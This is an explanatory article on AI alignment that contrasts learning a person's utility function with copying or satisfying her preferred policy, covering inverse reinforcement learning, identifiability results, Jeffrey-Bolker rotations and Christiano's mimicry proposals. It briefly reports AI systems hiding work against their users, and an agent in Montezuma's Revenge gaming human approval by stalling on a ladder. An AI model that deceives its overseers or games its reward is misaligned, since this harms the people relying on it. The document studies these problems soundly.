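# Following a human's preferred policy instead of learning the human's utility function

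## What is the difference between learning a policy and learning a utility function?

Value learning is one approach to AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what the people they serve want. The system infers from evidence what a person wants and represents this as a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. It then takes the actions that score best on that function, based on its own predictions of what will happen. A smaller body of work focuses on the person's choices instead. The system does what the person would do, would approve of, or would want it to do given what the person believes, and it may never need to determine what the person ultimately values. The two approaches often lead to the same action, but they differ when the person and the system expect different things to happen.

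### Policies, utilities and beliefs

A policy is a rule that says which action an agent takes in each situation. Researchers usually allow the rule to be probabilistic. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write an expert's policy as a function from states of the environment to probability distributions over actions. Under such a policy, a driver at a certain junction might turn right on most days and left on the others. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) define the situation as everything that has happened to the agent so far. People have policies too. A person's choice function is their policy seen from outside, a mapping from the options and information they have to the option they pick. An observer could fill in parts of it by watching the person over time.

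Nobody can watch a utility function in the same way. It also picks no action by itself, because an agent rarely knows for certain which outcome an action will bring. The missing ingredient is a set of probabilities, and decision theory combines the two into expected utility. For each action, the agent lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the utility of each by its probability, and adds up the results:

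EU(a) = Σ P(o | a, e) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o

Here U is the utility function, and P(o | a, e) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, given its epistemic state e, which is what the agent knows and believes at that moment. A rational agent, in the textbook sense, takes the action with the highest expected utility. The probabilities depend partly on the agent's prior, which is the set of probabilities it assigns before it sees the evidence. Two people can read the same prospectus and make different forecasts, without either making a reasoning error, because they started from different priors.

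Expected utility maximization derives a policy from utilities and probabilities, so the policy reflects the agent's beliefs as well as its goals. A machine that learns a person's policy therefore picks up that person's beliefs too, including any mistakes. If the machine learns only the utility function, it still needs probabilities to choose a policy, and in value learning it uses its own.

### Inferring goals and copying actions

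Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the standard technique of value learning. An engineer supplies a record of what somebody did in various situations, a set of candidate reward functions (a reward is roughly the utility gained at each step), and an assumption about how a person with a given reward would behave, typically close to optimally with some noise. An algorithm then searches for a reward that would produce the recorded behaviour under that assumption. For example, if a commuter drives to work every day by the longer road along the river, IRL might infer a reward for pleasant views. If the river road closes, a planner with that reward could find her another scenic route that she has never driven. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe IRL as learning "why" an expert acts and ordinary imitation as learning "how", and they note that a system trained on the recovered reward can match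 or even outperform the expert. But the recovered reward depends heavily on the assumption about behaviour. If the commuter doesn't care about the view and takes the river road because she wrongly believes that the short road is jammed, the same drives fit a different reward.

Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce a demonstrator's actions. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the system learns from pairs of situations and actions to predict the action from the situation. It then carries out the action it predicts for the current situation. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper, contrasts behaviour cloning, which fits a policy directly to the demonstrations, with inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers a reward whose near-optimal policy imitates the expert. A system cloned from a commuter who takes the river road does the same because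 that route is in the data. If the road closes, the system can only rely on similarities between the new situation and the old ones. The method also doesn't aim to outperform the demonstrator. "Even a perfect imitator can only perform as well as the source," Leike and colleagues write in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training agents on learned reward functions.

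Both approaches can involve inferring a utility function, but they use it differently. In *Learn policies or goals?*, Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher behind several of the proposals below, responds to the objection that learning goals should be easier than learning policies, because the most compact description of a policy is often a goal plus a model of the world. He imagines having to earn the approval of an alien overseer. A sensible start would be to watch the aliens, run an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm on their behavior, and then help them get what they seem to want. An agent that aims at approval can therefore use goal inference as a tool, and over the long run it should earn at least as much approval as that simple strategy would. A value learner treats the inferred utility function as the final standard, whereas an approval-seeker treats it as an approximation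 and can depart from it whenever it predicts that the people concerned would object.

That argument assumes a learner good enough to discover and use the IRL strategy, and it leaves open how well any real system would predict the objections. But it does show that the approaches differ in what the system aims for, whatever methods it uses.

### One decision and four targets

Suppose Nora keeps her savings in a deposit account and has an AI assistant with authority to move them. A new fund closes to investors tonight. After processing everything available about the fund, the assistant assigns a high probability to its success. (Saying that an AI "believes" or "thinks" something is shorthand for probabilities of this kind.) Nora has heard of the fund and is convinced it will fail. She can't be reached until tomorrow, and no quick test could show who is right. She wants a secure old age and something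 to leave to her daughter, and the assistant has an accurate record of both aims, so they disagree only about the fund. The case follows a pattern from Abram Demski's *Policy Alignment* (2018), in which a plan looks good by the AI's probabilities and bad by the human's, and the AI has to decide before anyone can test the hypotheses behind the disagreement.

The assistant might aim to do what Nora would do in its place. This is mimicry, and in *Against mimicry* Christiano uses the name "copycat" for a system that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that. Nora is not software with access to a bank's interface, so "in its place" needs an interpretation. Christiano imagines the user operating the AI by remote control, in pursuit of her own interests, with outputs in the same format as the AI's. The user may see and know things that the AI does not, so the AI predicts her behaviour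 from the readings it has. If Nora were operating the assistant, she would leave the money where it is. The savings case also raises the reverse problem, because the assistant has read material that Nora has not. If the imagined Nora gets that material and the time to study it, she may act differently than she would with only what she knew this morning, and a designer has to specify which behaviour the system should copy.

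Alternatively, the assistant might aim at what Nora would approve of after reflection. Christiano (2014), in *Approval directed agents*, defines an approval-directed agent as one that estimates the rating its overseer, here Nora, would give each available action if she considered it at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Nora does not actually rate anything. In one of Christiano's versions, the agent estimates roughly how good she would rate an action, on a scale from 0 to 1, if she understood the current situation and had a few hours to decide.

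An assistant guided by Nora's approval can do more than one that mimics her. She would never spread her savings over forty bonds that mature in different months, because she would not know how to begin, but she might rate the idea highly if she saw it. With the fund, much depends on whether reflection changes her mind. If she is still as sceptical after a few hours with the figures, moving the money gets a low rating and the assistant does nothing. But the figures may also win her over. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano concedes that a formal version of the target needs a formal definition of "upon reflection", and in Nora's case that definition could determine whether the assistant moves the money.

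Under policy alignment, the target Demski proposes, the assistant does what Nora would want it to do given the beliefs she actually holds. It takes the action with the highest expected utility, calculated from both her utilities and her probabilities. Here she evaluates the whole event of the assistant seeing what it has seen and then moving the money. By her probabilities that ends badly, so the savings stay in the account. But Nora also has beliefs about the assistant, and if she thought its forecasts were reliable in cases like this one, she might want it to act on them even against her own hunch. Demski accepts a comparison with imitation learning but notes that an agent serving a person's preferences by that person's beliefs can still do things the person would never have thought of, or would have lacked the computing power to work out.

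An assistant that uses value learning moves the money, because it keeps Nora's utilities but replaces her forecast with its own probabilities. This appeals to defenders of value learning, since the better forecaster does the forecasting. Demski draws the opposite lesson, that an AI could know a person's utility function exactly and still do something the person strongly opposes.

Mimicry, approval and policy alignment are policy-level targets because each takes the person's choices or verdicts about actions as the standard. In *Act based agents*, Christiano similarly groups what a user would do and would approve of with the user's short-term instrumental preferences, meaning preferences about the next step rather than the final result. He admits that he cannot say exactly where the family ends. A chess player may have preferences about the move (castling looks best), its consequences (keep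 the bishop), the result of the game, the respect that a win would bring, and living a fulfilling life. Somewhere along that series, a preference about an action becomes a preference about the world, but many things change along the way and Christiano is unsure which one is important. Nora's example avoids this difficulty because it fixes her aims and varies only the beliefs.

### Who proposed what

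Christiano published the approval-directed proposal in December 2014. In later posts on his AI control blog, he developed it further and discussed mimicry and its problems. He offered the proposal as an alternative to goal-directed AI, the focus of most safety work at the time. He worried that a system with slightly wrong goals might work against its users and hide that it was doing so, whereas a system with a slightly wrong model of approval would probably just perform poorly.

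Demski came to the subject from decision theory. He says the idea of policy alignment grew out of a conversation with Andrew Critch, and that he wrote the post in response to a challenge from Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong, who was studying how hard it is to infer human values, had asked for concrete cases in which an AI with the right utility function would still be misaligned. Demski first called the proposal "policy approval" but dropped that name at Wei Dai's suggestion, partly because it sounded too much like the name of Christiano's proposal.

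In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Michael Cohen (2019) considered plain imitation. He imagined a group of people in a house with a computer, who see images, recordings and files and respond at the keyboard. A learning algorithm infers the group's policy from the keystrokes, and the designers then freeze the learned policy and run many copies of it much faster than human thought. Cohen asked whether enough copies could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. Two years later, Cohen and colleagues gave a formal treatment of imitation, in which the imitator is designed to underestimate the probability of each action and use the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator for help. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) replied to six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction.

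### Existing AI systems

Imitation was common in machine learning well before these debates drew on it. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, pointed out that object recognition systems copy human labellers, translation systems copy translators and transcription systems copy transcribers, though few of their engineers would have called this imitation. The main exceptions he saw were reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, and game-playing programs that optimise a score.

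Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, combine the two. Developers first train a model to predict text, most of it written by people, which amounts to imitating the writers. They then change the model by reinforcement learning. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) described all the leading language models of the time as reinforcement learners trained to stay close to a purely predictive "base policy". The training penalises KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty is large if the new policy often takes an action that the base policy almost never takes. Such a system contains a policy learned from human behaviour and a reward that stands in, more or less well, for what people want.

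Current research also uses approval. On the podcast AXRP (2025), the researcher David Lindner discussed a training method that gives an AI two rewards at every step. The first is for how well the step did at the task, and it is often zero for intermediate steps. The second, which Lindner calls a "non-myopic approval reward", reflects how much sense the action makes in the long term according to human judgement.

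## Can a utility function be recovered from what a person does?

Value learning requires inferring a utility function from behaviour. Even an AI that could predict everything a person does would face two obstacles. If the person is irrational, her actions don't reliably reflect her goals, and the AI has to work out which actions were mistakes. Even if she is perfectly rational, different combinations of beliefs and utilities would lead her to the same choices.

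### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R represents her goals, and the planner p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner covers everything about how well or badly she pursues her goals, including her biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. A pair fits her behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is her policy.

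Armstrong and Mindermann make the AI's job as easy as they can. They assume it already knows the person's policy π and how the environment works, so it can predict what she will do in every situation and would learn nothing more by watching her. It only has to split π into a planner and a reward.

Nora keeps her money in a deposit account. Perhaps she wants security and plans well. Or perhaps she wants to be poor, but plans so badly that she always picks the action that serves this aim worst. Or she may want nothing at all, and leave the money there out of a habit she would have whatever her goals were.

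Each of these explanations has an exact counterpart for any policy π. Suppose the reward function R_π gives 1 for the action that π prescribes and 0 for any other action. A rational planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, produces π from R_π. An anti-rational planner, which takes the action with the lowest, produces π from −R_π. An indifferent planner produces π from any reward function, including one that is zero everywhere, so every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. Knowing all of Nora's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any hypothesis about what she wants.

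An AI that can't rule out any reward function risks high regret, which is the gap between the best result available under a reward function and the result that the AI's policy achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which shows that whatever policy the AI follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. The AI can't rule out that this is the human's reward function.

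### Why the simplest pair may be the wrong one

When many hypotheses fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this preference, Occam's razor, would help here. They measured the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

Any pair that fits the behaviour already contains the policy π, because running p on R produces it. That step takes very little code, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. Each of the strange pairs above is π with a few extra lines. The indifferent planner's program, for example, is "ignore the reward and do what π prescribes". These pairs are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be, and a preference for simplicity gives an AI no reason to reject them.

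The true planner-reward pair is probably longer, because it has to specify how far the person falls short of her own goals in each situation, which the policy alone doesn't contain. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would include the strength of this bias for each kind of purchase, and would depend on contested judgements about what counts as a bias. Psychologists have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument for the other one. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true pair is longer, since nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable planner-reward pair.

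Even without the conjecture, we can show that simplicity doesn't determine the sign of the reward. If (p, R) is the true pair, and −p is the planner that treats any reward as p would treat its negative, then −p applied to −R gives the same result as p applied to R. The program for the reversed pair needs only two extra minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether Nora wants security or its opposite.

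Program length depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the true pair takes a single character. The results hold for languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered other measures of complexity. Counting running time doesn't help, and neither does penalising only the planner or only the reward, because one half of each strange pair is trivial. A rule that both halves must be about equally complex would exclude these pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect others to take their place.

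### What prior knowledge can add

People constantly infer what others want, and they often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, which they can't have learned from behaviour alone. An AI that started with some of these assumptions might infer the rest from data. According to *Policy Alignment*, Armstrong is optimistic that prior information about people can supply what their behaviour doesn't reveal.

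Some of that information seems easy to supply. If an AI assumes that people generally serve their own goals better than they would by acting at random, it can rule out the anti-rational and indifferent versions of Nora. But this leaves the version in which she is perfectly rational and her reward is R_π, which implies that when she mistypes an account number and sends money to a stranger, she wanted the stranger to have it. To distinguish her mistakes from her wishes, the AI needs much more detailed knowledge of how people make mistakes. The same difficulty arises when somebody else influences her. If she buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, her behaviour fits two explanations: she wanted the product, or the advertisement overrode what she wanted.

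A poker hand in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper shows how beliefs make it harder to recover a utility function from behavior. Alice has a full house and can lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. The cards make that unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. Her call is rational under both explanations, even though her rewards in this hand under one are the exact negatives of her rewards under the other.

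If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether it had used the cards or Bob's behaviour, provided the variable names meant what they seemed to mean, but a brain has no such labels. An observer could also wait for a hand in which Alice knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would settle the question in practice, but only because people already make many assumptions about other people.

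### Trading probability against utility

Further observation can distinguish between the two readings of Alice, but some combinations of beliefs and utilities lead to exactly the same choices. Demski calls the change from one such combination to another a Jeffrey-Bolker rotation, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In their version of decision theory, a person assigns both a probability and a utility to propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities.

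Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets out how far a person's preferences determine these numbers. Start with probabilities P and utilities U, choose four constants a, b, c and d, and for every proposition A define

P′(A) = P(A) × (cU(A) + d)

U′(A) = (aU(A) + b) / (cU(A) + d)

The new numbers represent the same preferences as long as three conditions hold:

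- ad − bc > 0
- cU(A) + d > 0 for every proposition A with a place in the preference ordering
- cU(T) + d = 1, where T is the proposition that is certain to be true

The second condition keeps the new probabilities positive, and the last makes them add up to 1. Multiplying the two formulas together gives P′U′ = aPU + bP. Both P and PU add up across mutually exclusive cases, so P′ and P′U′ do too, and the new utilities are therefore probability-weighted averages under the new probabilities. The slope of U′ as a function of U is (ad − bc)/(cU + d)², which is positive under the first condition, so the new utilities rank everything in the same order as the old ones.

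If c is 0, the probabilities stay the same and only the scale and zero point of the utilities change, as when converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Any other value of c mixes beliefs with utilities.

Suppose Tom is deciding whether to write to an old friend. The friendship is either still alive (L) or over (N). Tom gives each combination of action and state a probability of 1/4, since Jeffrey's theory also assigns probabilities to a person's own actions. If the friendship is alive, writing is worth 2 to him and silence 0. If it is over, either action is worth −1. With a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/4 and d = 1, all the conditions hold, because ad − bc is 1, the factor cU + d is at least 0.75, and Tom's average utility over the four combinations is 0.

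| World | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom writes, L | 0.25 | 2 | 0.375 | 1.33 |
| Tom writes, N | 0.25 | −1 | 0.1875 | −1.33 |
| Tom stays silent, L | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Tom stays silent, N | 0.25 | −1 | 0.1875 | −1.33 |

The probability that the friendship is alive rises from 0.5 to 0.625. Writing has an expected utility of 0.5 and silence −0.5 on the original numbers, and 0.44 and −0.57 on the new ones, so Tom writes in both cases. The rotation changes the ratio between utility differences as well as their scale. Originally, if the friendship was alive, Tom gained 2 by writing, twice the difference between silence in a living friendship and silence in a dead one. After the rotation, both differences are 1.33. An observer can't tell from his preferences whether he is doubtful about the friendship and cares a great deal about writing, or is more hopeful and cares less.

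Before the rotation, the chance of L is 0.5 whether Tom writes or not. Afterwards it is 0.67 if he writes and 0.57 if he doesn't, as if his own letter were evidence that the friendship had survived. Demski found the same effect in *probability is real and value is complex* when he rotated the beliefs of a traveller at a fork in the road. The traveller's choice of path becomes evidence about which world he is in, yet he takes the same path as before. An observer could reject the rotated Tom because people don't reason this way. That may well be right, but the observer would have to assume it about Tom's beliefs rather than infer it from what he does.

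One reader of that post pointed to something similar to the rotation in how finance handles risk. Analysts who price derivatives often use "risk-neutral" probabilities and treat investors as indifferent to risk, but the same behaviour also fits risk-averse investors with different probabilities.

### Can further choices undo the rotation?

Leonard Savage's version of decision theory, which is closer to what economists commonly use, gives each person a unique set of probabilities, while Jeffrey's does not. Broome traces this difference to the preferences each theory uses as data. Savage has people rank gambles that attach any outcome to any event, including impossible gambles, such as one that brings fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. In Jeffrey's theory, people rank only propositions, each with the probability they actually give it. An AI can't watch anyone choose an impossible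 gamble, but it can ask about one.

Ordinary bets are more practical. An observer could offer Tom a bet that pays ten dollars if the friendship turns out to be alive, and see how much he would pay for it. This measures his probability only if ten dollars is worth as much to him after losing a friend as after finding one again. Savage's uniqueness result also depends on which outcomes the theorist treats as equally good in every state. So a few bets can narrow down Tom's beliefs a good deal, but only if the observer assumes something about his utilities.

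A commenter on *Policy Alignment* suggested another way to tell probabilities from utilities, which is that probabilities change with new information and ideal utilities don't. But the same is true after a rotation. If Tom learns that the friendship is alive, both versions of him drop the N worlds and rescale their probabilities in the standard way, and neither changes the utilities of the remaining worlds.

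The one exception in Jeffrey's theory is a person whose utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. The rotation is then impossible, because any value of c other than 0 would make some probabilities negative. Broome notes that nobody has explained intuitively what such preferences would be like, so it is hard to tell whether anyone has them.

Demski designed policy alignment so that it wouldn't matter which set of numbers is right, since both versions of Tom want the AI to do the same things.

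### Learning from several environments

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning avoids both problems by specifying how the person plans and assuming that she understands her environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies three standard models of behaviour. In the simplest, the person always acts optimally. In the Boltzmann-rational model, she chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run value and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. In the maximal causal entropy model, she maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping her behaviour random.

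Even with the planner fixed, many rewards fit. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has an exact formula for the maximum-entropy model. Leaving out the time index, it is

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)]

Here s is the current situation, a the action, s′ the next situation and γ the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. The function ν can give any value to any situation, and each choice of ν yields exactly one reward that explains the policy. If ν is zero everywhere, the reward is the logarithm of how often the person takes each action, which only restates her habits. The paper narrows the choice with a preference for rewards that have a simple structure. Simplicity can help in this way once the planner is known.

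*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls the same ambiguity a "state-dependent potential" and adds that no estimation method can remove it using expert behaviour alone. For example, suppose an AI infers that a commuter gets ten extra points for turning left towards a tunnel and loses ten points for driving through it. The points cancel, so they don't affect her route. But if the city rebuilds the junction so that the left turn leads to a park, an AI that plans with this reward still counts the ten extra points, and no later loss cancels them. Skalse and Abate conclude more generally that, for all three standard models, the ambiguity is harmless while the AI stays in the environment where it learned the reward, but there is no guarantee that the reward will work in a new one.

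Watching the same person in several environments helps. If the AI had seen the commuter use both junctions, it could have discarded the spurious ten points. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that a reward learned in sufficiently different environments will transfer successfully, even if those environments don't determine it completely. The choice of environments matters too. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds with the same reward features but different layouts. An AI that learns only in the first can fail in the second, but learning in the second yields a reward that works in both.

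These results don't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. They show that even a complete description of what a person would do in every situation isn't enough to determine her goals unless we also know how she plans. Observing her in more environments helps only if the researcher's model of how she plans is right in each of them.

### Wrong models of the person

No researcher expects the model to be exactly right, so it matters how much damage a small error does. Skalse and Abate find that the standard models tolerate some errors but are highly sensitive to others. Slight mistakes about the discount factor, or about transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead to each new situation), can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Both kinds of mistake are easy to make. IRL usually assumes that people discount the future at a constant rate, but much research suggests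 that they discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. And a person with false beliefs about the world, like the commuter who wrongly thinks that the short road is jammed, plans with different transition probabilities from the ones the AI assumes.

These mathematical results describe the worst case, and typical errors may be smaller. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the reward, but better models reduced them. That somewhat supports Armstrong's optimism. Another option is to learn the model of behaviour from data, though Shah and colleagues (2019) had serious practical difficulties doing this.

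*Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), describes an easy mistake to make when learning from human choices. People value many things as means to something else, and an AI that ignores this may treat the means as ends. In Van Roy's example, an agent waits in a common state, where the reward is 0, for a chance to move to an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can go on to a goal with a large reward M, after which it returns to the common state for a long time. Suppose the AI mistakenly assigns the intermediate state a reward of M/20 because people like to see the agent there. If each round trip takes about a hundred steps, the AI calculates that going for the goal earns roughly M/100 per step and staying in the intermediate state earns M/20. So the AI stays, and its true reward is −1 at every step, the worst average available.

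Something similar happened in an experiment by Christiano and colleagues (2017) with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, and human judges evidently favoured clips in which the agent made progress. The trained agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stalled there. Van Roy describes a remedy from his work with Henrik Marklund. Their model of human choice includes a separate term for the value people expect after the clip ends, and the AI learns this term along with the reward.

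Other researchers try to model the beliefs or the irrationality directly. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains some irrational behaviour as the result of imperfect memory and infers the details from what a person does. But it assumes that both the person and the AI know how the environment works, and its authors doubt that their memory model would capture realistically sophisticated agents. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) goes further with beliefs. It uses rational inattention, a model in which people weigh the benefit of information against the cost of acquiring it. For a benchmark case without unobserved differences between people, the paper shows that an economist can recover part of the utility function without knowing people's priors, which may be wrong. Only certain features of the rest can be recovered without knowing the prior, but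 once all the utilities are known, so is the prior. The result relies on a specific model in which separate observable factors affect separate parts of the decision. With that much structure, beliefs and utilities can be separated, so the rotation does not mean that a person's beliefs can never be learned.

### What behaviour does settle

All the planner-reward pairs that fit Nora produce the same policy, and all the rotations of Tom's numbers give the same preferences. An AI that aims to match their choices therefore doesn't have to work out which pair or rotation is correct. It can predict that Nora will leave her savings alone without knowing whether she is cautious, perverse or indifferent.

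But Armstrong and Mindermann give their AI the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. A real AI has only a limited record of behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that rewards can vary freely in situations the expert never reaches, and the record doesn't determine the policy there either. If nobody has ever offered Nora an investment fund, her record is consistent with both accepting one and refusing. As with the commuter's closed river road, the AI has to go beyond the record, and a guess about her goals is a natural place to start. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) cites this problem as a reason for learning rewards.

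Still, a wrong guess about Nora's policy is easier to detect than a wrong guess about her utility function. If the AI predicts that she will refuse the fund, somebody can offer it to her and find out. But no choice she makes could show whether she is a good planner who wants security or a perfectly bad planner who wants the opposite.

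## What goes wrong when an AI copies what the human would do?

An AI that mimics Nora predicts what she would do if she operated it by remote control, and then does it. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano finds more merit in this idea than its simplicity suggests. An accurate copy won't carry out a plan to seize power unless Nora would do so in its place, and the reason is clear without technical knowledge. The AI can still use ordinary problem-solving methods as part of its prediction. For instance, it can run a planning algorithm to predict which plan she will follow.

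His main objection is that machines will rarely be able to copy a person exactly. Designers then have to decide which imperfect copy is best, and several natural measures of closeness would lead them to choose a useless one.

### The closest copy can be the useless one

Suppose a person shows a robot how to stack blocks. In 95% of trials she succeeds in about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks in ten seconds, but it can also reproduce the collapse almost perfectly. Everyone wants the robot to take the ten seconds and succeed, but the person never demonstrates a slow, successful stack.

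Two standard measures compare q, the robot's distribution over results, with p, the person's distribution. The sums run over the three possible results: a fast stack, a slow stack and a collapse.

Total variation distance = ½ Σ |q(x) − p(x)|

KL divergence from robot to person = Σ q(x) ln(q(x) / p(x))

Christiano doesn't calculate these measures for his example, but they are easy to work out:

| Robot's policy | Blocks stacked | Chance of matching the person in a trial | Total variation | KL divergence |
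|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 0% | 5% | 0.95 | 3.0 nats |
| Fails 5% of the time, otherwise stacks slowly | 95% | 0.25% | 0.95 | infinite |
| Always stacks slowly | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | infinite |

The robot that always fails has the best chance of doing what the person does. It also has the only finite KL divergence from robot to person, ln(1/0.05), because the other two robots sometimes do something she never does. Total variation ranks constant failure above constant slow success, but gives the same score to the robot that fails 5% of the time. For either of these two tied robots, a judge who saw a single trial, equally likely to come from the person or the robot, could identify the source with 97.5% accuracy. Minimising total variation could therefore select the useless robot, but wouldn't have to. The KL divergence in the other direction, from person to robot, is infinite for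 all three, because none of them ever produces a fast stack. Behaviour cloning usually minimises the divergence in that direction, so it can't rank these robots.

An engineer could choose a measure that counts a slow stack as close to a fast one and far from a collapse. This would work for blocks only because the engineer already knows that the finished pile matters more than the speed. Nobody has a good measure for tasks such as writing an essay. Christiano concludes that the outcome of mimicry depends on how a particular system approximates a target it can't reach, so mimicry no longer guarantees that the AI "never does anything you wouldn't do". Designers could use maximisation instead. They could infer what result the person wants, which brings back the problems of recovering a utility function, or have the AI maximise a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour.

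### Adapting the demonstration to the machine

Christiano also proposed a way to keep imitation by having the person change how she does the task. His post on the website Arbital, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, describes a game with three players: Hugh, a human demonstrator; Arthur, the AI that should learn the task; and Eva, a second AI. In each round Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task, and Eva guesses who produced which result. Arthur only tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh has to complete the task every time, but he does it in a way that Eva will mistake for Arthur's.

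With the blocks, Eva would first learn that three-second stacks come from Hugh. Hugh then slows down and always takes ten seconds, which he never did before. If the slower pace also prevents collapses, Arthur can now pass for Hugh by stacking slowly, and a collapse would show Eva that the stack was Arthur's.

The method can teach Arthur a task only if he and Hugh can both do it in ways that Eva can't distinguish. Christiano calls this the "intersection" of their abilities, and it may be much smaller than what either player can do. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection includes no movement. The method also fails if Eva can't recognise success, since Arthur could then pass for Hugh while failing at the task. Hugh also has to understand Eva well enough to know what would look to her like Arthur's work. He might learn this by trial and error, from Eva's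 explanations, or by inspecting a model that her designers have made transparent.

Playing the game for every decision would take up a lot of Hugh's time, so Christiano suggests that Arthur should usually act without him. Occasionally the system pauses, Hugh works out an action without seeing Arthur's, and Eva guesses which is which. Arthur gains a point if Eva is wrong and loses one if she is right. Arthur chooses every action to do well in this test, assuming the action will be tested.

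### Copying by way of a reward

The game closely resembles an older algorithm. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered tasks such as driving, which experts can demonstrate even though they can't write down the reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the situation, R = w · φ(s). One feature might record whether the car has just hit something, another whether it is in the middle lane. Any policy π produces a certain expected total of each feature, with later amounts discounted by γ:

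μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

The value of the policy is w · μ(π), so two policies with the same totals are equally good whatever the weights are. The algorithm therefore looks for a policy that matches the expert's totals:

1. Estimate the expert's totals from the demonstrations, and start with any policy.
2. Find the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin.
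3. Stop if that margin is no more than a small number ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

Finally, the designer mixes the policies by drawing one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average totals within ε of the expert's. This mixture performs within ε of the expert under the true reward. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

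In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, also on Arbital, Christiano maps his game onto this algorithm. Hugh corresponds to the expert, Eva to step 2 and Arthur to step 4. The weights in step 2 define a classifier that gives high scores to behaviour that resembles the expert's, and a support vector machine, a standard classification method, can find them.

Step 2 is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, but the algorithm may never recover the expert's actual reward. It doesn't need to, because matching the expert's feature totals is good enough for every reward that the features can express. The ambiguity that causes so much trouble for value learning therefore does no harm here. If the features leave something out, performance falls in proportion to the reward they miss. But matching the totals also means that the mixture can't do noticeably better than the expert, and that it reproduces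 every expert quirk that shows up in those totals.

Christiano calls this conservative copying. A conservative learner aims to do at least as well as the expert according to every preference in some large class, so it has to stay close to what the expert does. A liberal learner uses value learning and may act quite differently. In *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, Christiano prefers the conservative kind because he doesn't trust value inference to judge policies very unlike the expert's.

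Abbeel and Ng assume that the learner can maximise any of these rewards as well as the expert can, so it can always find a policy that passes for the expert's. Christiano considers the case where it can't. Suppose that a human player of a video game sometimes collects a star, and the AI can't learn to do this. Eva may decide that any player who collects a star is human. Arthur then spends its time chasing stars and scores badly, although it could have matched the human's score in other ways. In Christiano's version, Hugh notices Eva's rule and stops collecting stars, so Eva has to find another difference. If Arthur can't copy the way Hugh moves around the game world, Hugh might control his character through an AI that accepts instructions such as "move to point X", so that his path looks less human.

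### Copying people can be harder than beating them

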